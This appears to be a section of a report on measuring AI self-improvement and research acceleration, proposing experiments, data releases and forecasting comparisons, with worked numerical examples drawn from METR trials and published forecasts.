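Huxiu published four criteria for self-improvement in September 2026. The improvements must last, the system must run its own loop, the improved system must be better at making the next improvement, and the gains must hold up on hidden tests without loss of control. According to the article, existing systems meet the first two, but there is too little public evidence that they meet the third, and AIDE² did not settle the question.

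To test directly whether an improved agent is better at improving other agents, researchers would have an old agent and its improved successor each rewrite a copy of the same third agent, using the same chips and budget. They would then compare the two rewritten versions on hidden tasks. They would have to repeat this many times, because luck strongly affects any single attempt.

The successor might paste its own code into the third agent, which would then improve without any new idea. Researchers could control for this by giving both agents the successor's code to read. Any advantage the successor still had would have to come from improving on that design.

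Even a clear win wouldn't show that progress compounds. Burtsev argues that fast progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of self-amplification, and that researchers need to measure the feedback and the rising difficulty separately over several development cycles. They could do this by having both agents work on an easy target and a harder one. The numbers here are invented:

| Points gained by | On the original third agent | On a version already improved once |
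|---|---|---|
| The old agent | 10 | 7 |
| The new agent | 13 | 9 |

The new agent is about 30% better than the old one at improving either version. But the easy gains are gone, so in a second round the old agent would add only seven points and the new agent adds nine, compared with ten in the first round. To add ten points again, the new agent would have to be about 43% better than the old one (10 ÷ 7).

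Percentage points are also a poor unit of progress, because going from 90% to 95% may be much harder than going from 50% to 55%. Burtsev instead measures capability by the cost of completing a fixed set of tasks to a fixed standard, and counts each halving of that cost as equal progress.

### Hidden methods over several generations

InnovationEval asked models to match one human training method they had never seen. The design is good, but one question is too few. Suppose the dispute is whether a model would match such methods 30% of the time or 10%. The model would fail a single test 70% of the time at the higher rate and 90% of the time at the lower rate. Someone who thought the higher rate had a 30% chance of being correct would therefore lower that chance only to 25% after one failure.

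A test with twenty hidden methods would be far more informative. A model with the 30% rate would match at least five of them about 76% of the time, compared with about 4% for a model with the 10% rate. This would take 60,000 GPU-hours for each model at InnovationEval's budget.

Each generation of models needs to be tested on new methods, because the old ones soon enter the training data. But scores could then rise just because the latest methods were easier to discover, so older models need to be tested on them too. Their training ended before those methods were published, so the comparison is fair as long as they can't search the internet.

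AI companies' unpublished discoveries are the best supply of hidden methods. The companies could run the test privately and release only the scores, but outsiders would then have to trust that the models had not trained on internal code and documents, which might describe the answers.

### Progress with the same chips

The most direct test of self-sustaining acceleration is to stop adding people and chips. Leading companies are unlikely to do that across their whole business, but one could give a single research group a fixed number of staff and chips for two years and record how long each doubling of algorithmic efficiency took.

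The group could not use the company's newest models, because the company would have trained them on its growing supply of chips. The group would have to train its own AI assistants within its fixed allowance of chips. It would also need to record every idea it took from outside, since a steady flow of other people's discoveries could look like self-sustaining progress. Even then, a two-year test would detect only strong feedback, because the first few doublings take almost the same time just above the threshold as just below it.

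A single jump can also look like a faster trend. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew the chart of Anthropic's capability index from METR's assessment and showed that the data also fitted quite well with a jump when Mythos arrived, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. Telling a jump from a faster trend would require results from several later generations of models and a rule, written down beforehand, for deciding between them.

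A METR study of the nanoGPT speedrun, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, is a small version of this test. Human labour on the speedrun costs roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The agent found its first gains cheaply, but spending more than a few thousand dollars on a run brought almost no further gains. The agent's results come from one run, so they are a rough baseline. If later models kept finding gains at ten or a hundred times that spending, that would favour the optimists.

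Cunningham and colleagues also suggest giving teams random amounts of labour and experimental computing, to see how far one can replace the other. They acknowledge that this would be expensive. A cheaper version would use AI labour in place of people, and the cheapest option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both.

The managers' answers might not settle much. If labour and chips matter equally and replace each other fairly easily (σ = 1), doubling the number of researchers would multiply research effort by 1.41. If they replace each other poorly (σ = 0.5), it would multiply research effort by 1.33, and no manager could reliably tell the difference. With a hundred times the labour, the multipliers would be 10 and about 2. No manager has experience of such a large increase, but a company could test it by giving a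 team a hundred times as many agents and measuring the result.

### Teams with and without the newest models

METR's developer trials show how hard it is to compare people working with and without AI. The repeat of the early-2025 trial began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks.

| Group | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
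| Ten of the same developers, later | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Neither later result rules out a speedup of zero. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a 2026 reanalysis of the trial, found speedups from 5% to 25% depending on the task and developer, compared with an overall estimate of 6%. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that the true speedup was probably larger than the raw data suggest.

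One reason is that developers chose which tasks to submit before the tasks were randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. Between 30% and 50% of them said they held back some tasks they didn't want to do without it. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. Suppose someone has ten 20-hour tasks, and AI cuts eight of them to 18 hours and the other two to two hours. AI then saves 26% of the total time, but if the developer holds back the last two, the measured saving is only 10%. Some participants also left tasks unfinished when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of them.

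METR has considered assigning each developer to use AI on all of their tasks or none of them. Developers would have less reason to hold back tasks, but more of them might refuse to join, and the trial would need more people to detect the same effect. METR's other options include shorter trials with better pay, fixed tasks, and records of how developers use AI in their ordinary work. METR regards surveys as a flawed but useful complement, because they are cheap and can cover questions that are otherwise very hard to study.

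When an AI company releases a new model to its staff, it could avoid much of the refusal problem by randomly choosing which teams get the model immediately and which get it three months later. Everyone would keep the previous model in the meantime, and people would probably accept a short wait more readily than a ban on AI. The comparison would also measure how much the new model adds over the previous one, a figure needed to model compounding.

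The company should judge the teams by their research results rather than their coding speed, which doesn't include the time people spend waiting for experiments. The graders shouldn't know which model each team used. Each team also needs a fixed share of chips. Otherwise the teams with the new model might take chips from the rest, and the company would credit the model with gains that came partly from slowing down the other teams.

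The biggest problem may be finding enough teams. If the value of a team's results typically varies by half the average, a trial with ten teams in each group would have a margin of error of about 44 percentage points, too wide to distinguish a 30% gain from none. With 100 teams in each group, the margin would be about 14 points, but few companies have that many comparable research teams. Swapping the models between teams and repeating the trial would help, though teams that used the newer model first would carry what they learned from it into the second round.

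### Fields that no evaluator covered

To find out whether gains spread beyond the fields that the research loop scores, outside experts could write secret tests in other fields, such as teaching or mediation. The company would then train two models with the same chips and data, one with the loop's discoveries and one without. The second model is essential because a larger training run could also raise scores on these tests.

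A single comparison could show that discoveries spread, but not whether they will keep spreading. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms can accelerate while broad capabilities do not, if successive improvements in algorithms add less and less to the broad ones.

Suppose one doubling of efficiency takes a year and adds four points to the secret tests, the next takes six months and adds two, and the one after takes three months and adds one. Efficiency gains are accelerating, but broad ability still rises by four points a year.

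The pattern could reverse if a narrow loop made the right discovery. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that learns from few examples and keeps updating its weights after release. A flat result on the secret tests would therefore be good evidence about discoveries so far, but weaker evidence about later ones.

These tests also only cover work that somebody can judge. Once a company sees its scores, it has a reason to train on those fields, so the experts would need new tests for each round.

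### Data that companies could release

Some questions need no new experiment because AI companies already hold the records. Cunningham and colleagues consider the biggest unknowns to be how fast algorithms improve inside companies, how spending divides between people, chips and data, and how much AI itself contributes to research. They ask for these kinds of data:

| Data | What it would help to establish |
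|---|---|
| Computing used to train models since 2024, including post-training | How fast algorithms are improving |
| Algorithmic efficiency at several model sizes | Whether new algorithms help only large models |
| Staff numbers by seniority and by role | How much human labour goes into research |
| Spending on experiments and on running AI for research, by area and over time | Which inputs are growing and which might hold research back |
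| Total research spending, with an index of input prices | How fast overall research effort is growing |
| AI's results on real training problems, and the share of advances it produces | How much AI contributes by itself |
| Randomised trials of more capable models | How much each gain in capability speeds up research |
| Interviews with staff about AI's weaknesses | Which parts of research still need people |
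| Spending on data, revenue, and the effect of better models on the cost of raising money | Whether better AI pays for more chips and data |

The result can depend on the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers, and Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on this share. Suppose the computing that a company uses to run AI researchers grows 100-fold in a year while its other research inputs triple. Total research effort roughly triples if running those AIs takes 1% of research spending, and grows about sixfold if it takes 20%. If efficiency still triples, self-sustaining acceleration would require research effort to rise by about 16% per point on the capability index in the first case and 25% in the second.

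Anthropic redacted much of what METR saw to avoid helping competitors. But disclosing growth rates and shares of spending would reveal much less than disclosing training methods, and those figures are most of the models' inputs.

### How forecasters have done

Forecasters predicted 2025 AI progress quite well a year ahead. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a median forecast of 40% on FrontierMath, a test of extremely hard mathematics, and an actual result of 40.7%. But the median forecast on Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills, was 20 percentage points too low.

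Forecasts over longer periods were less accurate. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024: AI solves a mathematics problem like the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054 | OpenAI's agents produced a computer-checked proof for the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 |
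| Todd, August 2025: 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Superforecasters: OpenAI and Anthropic reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress | Events moved at 70% to 90% of its pace |
| Most forecasters: no large effect yet on GDP or employment | Correct |

Todd's own early forecasts were too slow largely because it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. Anyone who expected a return to the old rate would have missed many targets for the same reason, so these misses are weaker evidence of a permanent bias than the same number of independent misses would be.

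Forecasters also tend to be too sure of themselves. Carlini (2025) asked people for ranges they were 90% confident would contain the right answer. On one question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and so different that no answer could fall within more than half of them.

In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research judged that progress that year had been somewhat, but not much, faster than before (Greenblatt, 2025). By April 2026, in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he had raised his estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little below 30% (Greenblatt, 2026). An update of that size fits evidence that is a bit more than twice as likely if automation is coming by then as if it isn't.

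Greenblatt had also expected AI to make overall progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast in 2026. METR's main figures for Anthropic imply about 1.7. But METR would not be surprised if Anthropic's total acceleration were only 1.3, and if AI caused 80% of that increase, its contribution would be 1.24, within Greenblatt's range. Whether he was too cautious therefore depends on a very uncertain estimate.

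In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), Cotra writes that her January forecasts for AI's software skills in 2026 already seemed much too conservative a month later. Lifland and colleagues calculate that, if METR is right, AI's contribution to progress is now five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

The forecasts of a threefold acceleration are still unresolved. The question in the 2025 pilot was whether effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. METR found that the pace of progress at Anthropic had doubled, but this doesn't answer the question, because the finding covers one company and compares its recent progress with its own pace from March 2024 to October 2025.

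The heads of AI laboratories expect AGI soon. *'It's Soon'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis expects it within two to three years. Digg reports that on 25 November 2026 Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, gave a provisional 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028.

A single outcome can favour one forecaster over another, though it can't prove a 65% forecast right or wrong. Legg gives Minimal AGI a 65% chance of arriving by the forecast date. Suppose a sceptic gives it 15%. If it arrives by then, the result will favour Legg by 65 to 15, or about 4.3 to 1. If it doesn't, the result will favour the sceptic by 85 to 35, or about 2.4 to 1. They would have to agree beforehand what counts as Minimal AGI. They would also need records of who did the research, because human researchers with more chips could produce it too.
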